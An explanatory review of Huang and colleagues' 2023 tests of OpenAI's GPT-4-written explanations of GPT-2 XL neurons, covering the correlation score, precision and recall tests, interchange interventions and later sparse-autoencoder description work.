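# Huang et al.'s Tests of Natural-Language Explanations of Neurons

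## How OpenAI explained and scored GPT-2's neurons

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to describe the internal parts of other AI models. OpenAI made the largest such effort up to 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short English explanation, such as "days of the week", for every neuron in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Later that year, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the explanations that scored highest on OpenAI's own measure. On average, a neuron activated on 64 percent of the test examples that fitted its explanation, and only half of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. They also chose neurons by their explanations and changed the neurons' values to see whether the model's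 behaviour would change accordingly. On most tasks, this worked about as well as changing randomly chosen neurons.

Those results date from 2023 and concern one old model and one way of producing explanations, but the method is still in use. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a paper on newer alternatives that tries to go beyond activations, traces most work in the field back to OpenAI's procedure. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still call it the standard pipeline.

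### Neurons, activations and faithful descriptions

GPT-2 XL splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through 48 layers that revise it. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. A neuron is one unit of this feed-forward step. It takes a single numerical value at each token, its activation:

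$$a = f(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here **x** is the list of numbers for the token, **w** and *b* are weights that the model learned in training, and *f* is a fixed function that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. Huang and colleagues count a neuron as active on a token when *a* is above zero. Later layers compute with *a*, but the arithmetic doesn't specify what it means, so someone has to work that out.

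Researchers want to explain neurons because a model's outputs may not reveal how it arrived at them. OpenAI gave the examples of a model that relies on biased heuristics or engages in deception. People had long inspected neurons by hand, but that isn't feasible for a network with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Huang and colleagues list safety assessment, bias detection and model editing among the uses of a good description. Editing is perhaps the most demanding of these. To change what a model does with a concept, an engineer has to know which neurons represent it, and editing the wrong neurons will have no effect or an unwanted one.

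All of this requires descriptions that are faithful, meaning true to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and argue that researchers should measure faithfulness as a matter of degree. A reader who sees a handful of excerpts with the weekdays highlighted will easily find a phrase like "days of the week" plausible. Whether the phrase is faithful depends on all the text the reader has not seen, and on what the rest of the model does with the neuron's output. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a stand-in for it. A November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats validating such tests as an open problem.

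### From activations to an explanation, and back

OpenAI ran text from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which later reworked the method, describes the text as random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For a given neuron, OpenAI's program selected the excerpts with the highest activations, rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and listed each excerpt with one token and its number per line. GPT-4 received these lists, along with a few worked examples for other neurons, and wrote a phrase describing what the neuron responds to. OpenAI deliberately chose strongly activating excerpts, which produced better explanations than random text, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024).

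To find out whether the phrase was any good, OpenAI used GPT-4 again, this time as a predictor. In a fresh prompt, GPT-4 received the explanation and further excerpts in which the word "unknown" stood in place of every activation, and it had to estimate the missing numbers. It had no access to the neuron, only to the phrase. For each token the program read off the probability $p_k$ that GPT-4 gave to each value *k* from 0 to 10, and took the average:

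$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_k$$

If GPT-4 put half its probability on 8 and half on 10, for instance, the predicted activation was 9. The score is the correlation between the predictions *s* and the real activations *a* over the tokens of the test excerpts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A bar over a symbol marks an average. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means that the two are almost uncorrelated. Huang and colleagues call this the GPT-4 score.

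This example, with invented numbers, shows how the score behaves. Suppose GPT-4 has explained a neuron as "days of the week", and the test sentence is "On Monday she put the list on Google".

| Token | On | Monday | she | put | the | list | on | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (invented) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation (invented) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

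The correlation is 0.77. It would have been exactly 1 if the neuron had stayed at 0 on "Google", even though the prediction for "Monday" is slightly too high, because correlation ignores overall scale. A prediction of 4.5 for "Monday" would have given the same score as 9. Most of the row is zeros, which are easy to predict, so the score depends on one or two tokens. The explanation can miss nearly half of the neuron's total activity in this sentence and still score 0.77, which is a little disconcerting.

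Real scores are calculated from many more tokens than this. Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random, a sample small enough that a high score can hide errors. OpenAI included the top-activation excerpts because, as Atkinson and Feucht note, neurons activate rarely, so random text alone often gives the predictor almost nothing to predict.

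OpenAI checked its correlation score against human judgment, and found that people tended to prefer the explanations that scored well. It also compared the score with a more compute-intensive test that puts the predicted activations back into the running model. A low score can still mean either that the explanation is bad or that GPT-4 predicted poorly from a good one. Atkinson and Feucht report that in OpenAI's own comparisons, GPT-4 still predicted activations less well than humans did.

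### 307,200 explanations

OpenAI released an explanation and a score for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, which are spread evenly over 48 layers of 6,400. OpenAI said that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Lee and colleagues got a similar average, 0.12, when they ran OpenAI's original prompt on 480 randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, as the predictor. They attributed the failures partly to neurons that have no simple function to describe and partly to the method, which can miss a function that is there.

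In the same paper, explanations that experts rated highly were, in one setup, a poor guide to what the neurons did. Lee and colleagues rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They used only neurons that OpenAI's score marked as fairly interpretable (above 0.35). GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.4. On neurons chosen by the same rule, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.23 when GPT-3.5 had to predict activations from them. The comparison is rough, because the raters were five members of the team and some of the gap must come from GPT-3.5's weakness as a predictor.

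OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the total. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanations "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". There is some support for "most", since a correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions, suitably rescaled, account for nearly two thirds of the variation in the activations (0.8 squared). But the claim covers only the text on which the neuron is most active, and it rests on GPT-4's predictions. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues picked out the thousand highest-scoring neurons and found that they were mainly in the early layers.

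For their test of activations, Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 explanations from this group of 1,700. This choice favored OpenAI's method because it left out the 99 percent of explanations that OpenAI had less confidence in.

### Neurons with several meanings

One reason for the low scores is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many of them. Zhang and Wang conclude that when such a neuron activates, one cannot tell from its value alone which concept is present.

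Huang and colleagues found a neuron that is a real counterpart to the Google example above. GPT-4 had explained it as "days of the week", but the neuron also activated consistently on internet platforms, such as "Google" or "Facebook", when they followed the word "on". A person who saw only the weekday excerpts would have no reason to guess this. It is hard to cover both uses in a short phrase, and a phrase broad enough to do so would not predict much about when the neuron activates. When OpenAI released the data, it warned of this problem and also said that some neurons might represent a single concept that people have no word for.

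The difficulty also arises in other models. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in three more recent open models. They sorted the text that activates each neuron into groups and described each group separately, instead of giving the neuron a single description. They found about five distinct meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend on how finely the procedure divides the text, so the differences between models may not mean much, but the counts do suggest that one phrase per neuron is often the wrong format. Liu and colleagues still judge their descriptions by correlation with real activations, much as OpenAI did in 2023.

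### Information that a model encodes and information that it uses

Even if a neuron had only one meaning and its explanation predicted its activations perfectly, that would not show whether the model uses the neuron. A model encodes information if somebody can read it off the model's internal values, and uses that information if changing those values changes what the model does.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the two do not always go together. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual model that represents each word at a given layer by 768 numbers. (They call these numbers neurons, although they are not units of the feed-forward step.) They wanted to know which numbers matter for a grammatical property such as tense. The common approach was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a word's tense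 from the numbers, and to rank the numbers by how much they help it. Antverg and Belinkov compared two such rankings with a simpler one of their own, which uses no probe and ranks the numbers by how much their averages differ between, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked numbers and watched the model's output. For tense, a change succeeded if the model produced the same word in another tense, such as "made" instead of "makes". "Prepared" did not count, because it alters more than the tense. For English tense at layer 2, changing 30 numbers chosen by the plain ranking switched the tense in 38 percent of predictions. One of the probe-based rankings, which had been the best at picking small sets of numbers for a classifier to read, reached 26 percent and needed 150 numbers. The other did about as well as the plain ranking, at 39 percent with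 60 numbers, so probes do not always mislead. They concluded that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

In their experiments, setting numbers to zero had very little effect compared with shifting them towards the values typical of another tense or gender. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 numbers at layer 2 without affecting the output. A researcher who had tried only zeroing might have concluded that the model didn't use these numbers, even though shifting them the right way does change its predictions.

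OpenAI's score concerns only encoding. It compares an explanation with a neuron's activations and, as OpenAI acknowledged, leaves out the neuron's downstream effects. Huang and colleagues cite Antverg and Belinkov's distinction as their reason for testing explanations in two ways. In the observational mode, they check whether a neuron activates on all and only the text that its explanation describes. In the intervention mode, they change neurons' values and check whether behaviour that depends on the explained concept changes accordingly.

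## Does the neuron activate on what its explanation describes?

A language model works only with strings of text, so before Huang and colleagues could test an explanation, they had to settle which strings it covers. They took "years between 2000 and 2003" to cover "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with "the year before 2002" and every other way of referring to those years. That set is infinite, so in practice they used a finite sample of it. Write *Q* for all the strings in a test and *D* for the ones that fit the explanation. The explanation is correct for a neuron with activation *a* if, for every string *q* in *Q*,

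$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in D$$

For a string of several tokens, *a*(*q*) is the neuron's highest activation on any of them. The neuron has to activate on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else, so *Q* must also contain strings the explanation doesn't describe, such as "pizza".

A Type I error is a string that fits the explanation but leaves the neuron inactive. A Type II error is a string that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation. With *A* for the strings in *Q* that activate the neuron, the measures are

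$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap A|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of described strings that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating strings that the explanation describes. F1 stays near the lower of the two, so an explanation with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18.

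Here is a test of "years between 2000 and 2003" on eight strings. (GPT-2 XL's neurons can take slightly negative values.)

| String | Fits the explanation? | Activation (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | yes | 4.0 | correct |
| 2001 | yes | 3.5 | correct |
| 2002 | yes | 0.2 | correct |
| 2003 | yes | −0.1 | Type I error |
| 1999 | no | 2.8 | Type II error |
| 12:30 | no | 0.1 | Type II error |
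| pizza | no | −0.1 | correct |
| college | no | −0.1 | correct |

Three of the four years activate the neuron, so precision is 0.75. Five strings activate it and three of those fit the explanation, so recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. "Pizza" and "college" don't affect any of these figures, so adding easy strings on which the neuron is inactive can't improve an explanation's F1.

### How Huang and colleagues built the test

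For each of the 300 explanations, Huang and colleagues prepared two sets of sentences. To look for Type I errors, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and then write a sentence containing each one. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful" and "forgive".

To look for Type II errors, Huang et al. started from the neuron instead, searching a large corpus for text that activates it. They kept the surrounding sentences and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the explanation. Any activating word that GPT-3.5 rejects counts as a Type II error. In one sample prompt, the explanation is "color-related words" and the list of 20 words includes "green", "silver", "phoenix" and "hawaii". GPT-3.5 picked out five colors.

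A wrong judgment by GPT-3.5 would look like a fault in the explanation, so the team checked the data by hand. They found over 95 percent of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes concerned explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in its input tokens. For those explanations, they checked the pattern with a small program, and they removed wrong or ambiguous sentences from the test. As a baseline, they paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons.

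### Results

The explanations had a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. Random pairs had an F1 of 0.00, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. But on average, more than a third of the text an explanation describes did not activate its neuron. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62). Within the sample, the GPT-4 score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

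Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so perhaps each neuron covers only part of a concept. To check this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of *N* neurons. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts that the concept is present when the result is above zero. They compared randomly chosen neurons with neurons whose explanations most resembled the one under test.

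| Mean F1 | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by explanation | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Chosen at random | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The probe did better with more neurons, but the advantage of choosing them by explanation shrank from 0.31 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups already contain most of the relevant neurons. A probe can also reach most of the 0.73 score with 16 neurons that nobody selected for the concept, so the explanations contribute little to that score.

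### What the errors look like

Some Type I errors are hard to predict from the explanation. A neuron explained as responding to names of "mathematicians, scientists, and artists" activated on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking. Another, explained as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another.

Huang and colleagues also manually examined 100 explanations with Type II errors. Most of the neurons activated on text that shared a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation. In at least six cases, the neuron activated on the opposite of what the explanation described, for instance on "above" when the explanation was about the word "below".

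In one such case, which they examined closely, GPT-4 had explained a neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one adjective. For example, the pandemic had a "negligible" impact on the economy in one sentence and a "drastic" impact in its partner. The neuron's activations had similar distributions on the two sets of sentences, so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. The explanation is therefore too narrow rather than false, but somebody who used this neuron to detect minor changes would also detect major ones.

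The explanation "days of the week" has both kinds of error. Its Type I errors involve weekdays without "on" before them, and the neuron also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". "On" followed by a certain kind of name might describe the neuron better. If nearly all the excerpts where the neuron was most active had "on" before a weekday, GPT-4 would have had trouble finding that pattern in them.

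### How a high GPT-4 score can hide errors

It may seem odd that explanations with GPT-4 scores above 0.8 do so badly here. Huang and colleagues show how this can happen with an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the wrong explanation "year 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the explanation's precision is 0.5. The GPT-4 score, however, comes from five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. The top five contain "2000", which the explanation gets right. The mistake comes to light only if a random excerpt happens to contain "2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts does, the probability of drawing at least one is

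$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", then *p* is 0.001 and the probability is about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, the wrong explanation can get a perfect score. A test would need nearly 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of catching the error.

The argument depends on "2001" being absent from the top five excerpts, which may not be true in this example, since a text that mentions one year often mentions the next. The general point still holds, because random text rarely includes the case that would expose a mistake, while Huang and colleagues' test includes such cases on purpose.

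Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the test data, since they only describe a correlation. One team member noticed during the project that the explanations were too broad. The team also found that they could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

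### Is the criterion fair?

OpenAI's claim about its best explanations covered only top-activating text, whereas Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing. This convention is common, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines firing the same way. But it treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 4. In the invented test above, "12:30" is an error only because of this rule.

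The rule is strict about Type II errors and lenient about Type I errors. With a cut-off of 1 instead of 0, the invented neuron would be active only on "2000", "2001" and "1999". Recall would rise from 0.6 to 0.67, but precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 because "2002" would no longer count as active. A higher cut-off can never raise precision, since the number of described strings is fixed and raising the cut-off can't make more of them count as active. The mean precision of 0.64 is therefore the highest that any cut-off of zero or above could have produced on those sentences.

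Using zero as the cut-off probably accounts for only a small part of the errors. Training a probe on a single neuron amounts to learning a cut-off (and possibly reversing the direction), and this raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. A somewhat better cut-off may exist, because Huang and colleagues trained the probe on a different objective from F1.

A better objection to the recall figure is that an explanation could be right about a neuron's strongest activations and still lose recall on the weaker ones. Another is that recall depends on how many sentences of each kind are in the test. If the invented test had two more unrelated strings that activate the neuron, recall would drop from 0.6 to 0.43 with the same neuron and explanation. So the 0.50 does not estimate how much of a neuron's activity in ordinary text its explanation covers. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) also object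 that generated test sets of this sort are small and often depend on particular words, which makes them less suitable for abstract concepts.

The narrow range of scores may have weakened the correlation of −0.1, since all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1. Suppose that across all neurons, GPT-4 scores vary three times as much as in this sample and have a linear relationship with F1, with a correlation of 0.6. The standard correction for a restricted range then implies a correlation of about 0.24 in the sample. With 300 explanations, the 95 percent interval around −0.1 runs from roughly −0.21 to 0.01, which is below 0.24, so the narrow range alone is unlikely to hide a strong linear relationship. But the relationship might flatten out at high scores. Huang and colleagues' result shows that a score of 0.95 is no better than one of 0.8, but not whether 0.8 is better than 0.1, because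 they tested no low-scoring explanations.

### Tests of newer descriptions

Puri and colleagues came closer to answering that question, using neurons in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared a random sample of neurons with the 10 percent of the sample that did best on a simulation score like OpenAI's. Three of their measures concern activations:

- Clarity: a language model writes text from the description, and the measure captures how reliably this text activates the neuron more strongly than random text does.
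- Responsiveness: a language model rates whether samples of natural text express the concept, and the measure captures how reliably those that do activate the neuron more strongly than those that don't.
- Purity: on the same rated samples, this is the share of activating text that expresses the concept, averaged over all possible cut-offs. (They call this share precision, but in Huang and colleagues' terms it is recall.)

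The top 10 percent were only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. This is stronger evidence that a simulation score can miss a neuron's other meanings, because the comparison isn't limited by the narrow range of scores in the 2023 sample and doesn't depend on a cut-off at zero. However, the descriptions came from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on descriptions with high simulation scores, which may have made the score less informative.

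Many researchers now describe the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. This seems to have changed which errors are common. Using descriptions from their own pipeline, Puri and colleagues found that SAE features in Gemma-2-2B activated on less unrelated text than the model's neurons did (an average purity of 0.69 against 0.61), but that text written from the features' descriptions activated them less reliably (a clarity of 0.57 against 0.67). For example, one feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description was simply "belt". Sentences about belts that a language model writes from this description will mostly be Type I errors.

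Random text is a poor test of whether an explanation is too broad. For example, a neuron might respond to all weekdays or only to weekdays after "on". The sentence "Thursday is usually busy" can distinguish the two, but a recipe that mentions no weekdays can't. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They found that these sentences refute wrong explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also improved the quality of explanations by developing an explainer that refines them step by step.

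Overly broad descriptions were still common in 2026. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes as web development instructions. Text written from that description didn't activate the feature, because the feature responds to one programming language, Dart. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned descriptions into search patterns. About half the descriptions had a nearly perfect F1, and the rest had high recall but lower precision, to varying degrees. The nearly perfect scores are much better than those Huang and colleagues found in 2023, but search patterns suit descriptions of word form, which also had higher precision in the 2023 test.

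Closely related negative examples are not yet standard. *DECODE* (2026), a November paper on failures in automated interpretability, still computes its scores by comparing activating text with randomly sampled non-activating text. But it draws the activating examples from four levels of activation strength, not just the top. The lower levels matter because, in the SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, activations below the top range made up more than 98 percent of the total and were much noisier.

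Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that a more careful explanation can get a lower score under current scoring methods. The score they used measures how well a language model can tell from an explanation which sentences activate a feature. One automated explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent. A human expert tested the same feature with their own prompts and found that it also activates on "thus far" and "to date". The expert's explanation included these cases and specified the activating word in each phrase, but it scored 59 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra qualifications made the scoring model less accurate.

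## Does the neuron cause the behaviour its explanation suggests?

In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues asked whether a neuron is a causal mediator of the concept in its explanation. For a neuron explained as "years", this would mean that the year in the input affects the model's output through that neuron.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal mediation in interpretability, gives the usual measurement. Researchers run a model on an input *x* and record some measure *m* of its output, such as the probability of a word. They then run the model on the same input while forcing the mediator *z* from its natural value $z_1$ to another value $z_2$. The difference is the mediator's indirect effect:

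$$\text{IE} = m(x, z \leftarrow z_2) - m(x, z = z_1)$$

A large indirect effect means that the neuron affects the model's output, but not that it has anything to do with years, since setting it to an extreme value might just garble the output. Huang and colleagues therefore used changes for which they could predict what the model should answer.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs that the model handles correctly. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the source input is "The year after 2000 is" and the base input is "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter runs the model on the source and records the neuron's value, then runs it on the base and overwrites the neuron's value with the recorded one. The model computes everything else as usual. If the output is now 2001, the neuron carried the information about the year, which supports the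 explanation "years". Any other output counts against the explanation. If the output is still 2024, for example, the model got the year from somewhere else.

In symbols, the explanation holds for a task if, for every base *b* and source *s*,

$$\tau(M_{a_t \leftarrow \mathbf{z}}(b)) = \tau(M(s)), \qquad \mathbf{z} = \text{GetVals}(M(s), a_t)$$

*M*(*s*) is everything the model computes on the source, and **z** is the value that neuron *a* takes there at token *t*. On the left side, the model runs on the base with **z** in place of the neuron's own value. The function τ picks out the behaviour of interest, here the year the model predicts. The equation means that once the neuron has its value from the source, the model must behave on the base as it does on the source.

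An explanation is unlikely to pass for every pair, so Huang and colleagues report the share of pairs that satisfy the equation, called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If 64 of 256 pairs produced the source's answer, the IIA would be 25 percent. The experimenter can also measure IIA for a group of neurons by swapping all their values at once. To compute IIA@K, the experimenter ranks the neurons by how confidently a method assigns them the explanation, then swaps the top *K* percent. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, IIA@1 involves swapping 64 neurons.

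### Twelve tasks

Huang and colleagues expected concepts to be spread over many neurons, so they grouped similar explanations. For example, they put "numerical values related to quantity" and "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" under the concept of numbers. Six concepts cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27 percent of the total. They wrote two tasks for each concept because neurons with the same vague explanation can have different functions. A neuron in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might help compare two numbers.

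| Concept | Share of explanations | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres | Say whether one year comes after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense | Distinguish transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital | Name the city where a landmark stands |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose a pronoun that fits a name | Recall a politician's office |
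| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a tense to fit "last night" | Name the next day |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | Make a verb agree with a noun | Make a pronoun agree with a noun |

For each task, Huang et al. collected at least 30 words or phrases that GPT-2 XL handled correctly, then randomly paired the resulting inputs to get 256 pairs of base and source. In layers 1 to 24, they swapped values at the tokens that express the concept, such as the year, and in later layers at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. They took these positions from earlier research on how feed-forward layers process information, instead of trying every position and keeping the best.

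Base and source inputs are paired at random, so if half the names in the pronoun task call for "she" and half for "he", about half of the pairs have the same correct answer for both inputs. Such a pair satisfies the equation even if the swap does nothing. An IIA therefore means little without a comparison. Huang and colleagues compared ranking neurons by explanation score with ranking them at random and with ranking them by how well their activation tracked the concept, measured by how high it was on the concept's tokens and how low on the other tokens in the test inputs. They expected the top neurons in the activation-based ranking to have strong effects, and thought that a causal explanation should at least beat random selection.

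### Results

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations beat random selection. Ranking neurons by activation did much better than either method across the tasks, including numbers. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used the explanations to decide which weights to edit might as well pick neurons at random.

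Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose as Huang et al. swapped more neurons, and swapping whole layers had an effect on every task. The first layer had the strongest effect. The 20 percent of its neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, they found effects only when they changed several consecutive layers together. They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

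The results for rare concepts are weaker evidence against the explanations than they look. Only 0.1 percent of explanations concern plurals. If they were spread evenly, that would be about six neurons per layer, while the smallest group in the test was 1 percent of a layer, or 64 neurons. Most of that group must have had explanations about something else, so it's not surprising that it behaved like a random group. The same reasoning applies to time expressions, but not to verbs, which account for 9 percent of explanations and still did no better than chance.

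The intervention test also included many explanations that OpenAI had little confidence in. The 1,700 or so explanations with scores of at least 0.8 average only 35 per layer across all concepts. Even a group of 64 neurons for one concept will usually have included weaker explanations, except perhaps in the early layers, where most of the high scorers are. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that "even the most confident explanations" have little to no causal efficacy. This claim is somewhat too strong for the intervention test, because they ranked explanations by confidence but did not test the most confident ones on their own, as they did in the observational mode.

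### Did OpenAI claim that its explanations were causal?

When OpenAI released the explanations, it said that they describe a neuron's behaviour only as a function of the input text, "without saying anything about its downstream effects". It gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and "periods" would be an equally good explanation in both cases. One could therefore argue that Huang and colleagues tested a causal claim that OpenAI had not made.

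The objection is fair to OpenAI, but it defends the explanations only for uses where a correlation is enough. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm when a neuron activates on a dangerous topic works whether or not the model uses that neuron, provided the neuron activates reliably. Model editing requires the neuron to cause the behaviour. Detecting biased heuristics, which OpenAI hopes to do, probably does too, because a model can represent a person's gender without using it in a decision.

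The costlier test with which OpenAI compared its main score, the correlation, was in fact a causal one, the ablation score. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x))\right]}$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the model's next-token predictions at each point in a text *x*, and AvgJSD, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far two sets of predictions differ. The numerator is the change in output from replacing the neuron *n*'s real activations with *s*(*x*), the activations GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. The denominator is the change from replacing them with the neuron's average activation, μ. If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the output stays the same under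 the predicted activations, and 0 means the explanation is no more useful than the average activation.

OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score. But even a perfect ablation score wouldn't answer Huang and colleagues' question. If GPT-4 perfectly predicts the activations of the neuron for periods, the output doesn't change and the score is 1, whichever of its two possible roles the neuron has. The ablation score measures whether the predictions are accurate where accuracy matters to the output, while an interchange intervention measures whether the neuron's effect on the output is related to the concept.

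### Could the neurons matter without passing the test?

A neuron can mediate the behaviour and still fail the test if other neurons carry the same information. Suppose ten neurons each represent the year. If only one is swapped, the other nine still represent 2023, and the model may well answer 2024. The results also omit partial effects, because Huang and colleagues looked only at the most probable next token. A swap that raises the probability of 2001 from 1 to 30 percent counts as a failure if 2024 remains more likely.

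Redundancy of this kind does occur. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 neurons in three small recent models. A whole group could flip an answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two separate parts of the group could each flip it alone. In eight cases a single neuron was enough. That single neurons had no effect in the 2023 tests is therefore weak evidence against an individual explanation.

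Redundancy less easily explains the result of the comparison between groups. The activation-based ranking used the same tasks and the same positions in the text, and found groups of neurons that changed the answers. If the explanations had picked out similar neurons, the results would have been similar. The choice of tasks is still a weakness, because a neuron for locations might contribute to something other than recalling capitals and cities. Huang and colleagues accept that some untested task might support an explanation. They regard one success as strong evidence for it, and each failure as a reason for somewhat less confidence.

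However, the activation-based ranking had the advantage of being calculated from activations on the test inputs, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations months earlier from unrelated excerpts. The ranking's lead therefore overstates how much better a practical method could do, and I would treat it as a rough upper bound.

The comparison with random neurons doesn't depend on this advantage, and it is the more serious result for the explanations. The activation-based ranking didn't use information about the model's output either, yet it found neurons that matter, so much of the problem must lie in turning activations into an English phrase. Huang and colleagues found the failure unsurprising, given how poorly the explanations had matched activations in the observational mode.

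### Describing what a feature does to the output

Later researchers tried to describe a feature's effects directly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) cite the 2023 result as one reason for doing so in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They found an SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple phrase describes the text that activates it. Their intervention score measures how much more probable a second language model finds an explanation after reading text generated under the intervention than after reading ordinary text. They compare interventions of equal strength because a strong enough intervention can make any model produce output that is trivial to describe.

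In one late layer, features whose activations were hard to explain tended to have slightly more explainable effects. This suggests that a low score on activations is a poor reason to dismiss a feature as meaningless. Because activations and effects were given separate explanations, the comparison does not show that a good explanation of a feature's activations is a bad explanation of its effects.

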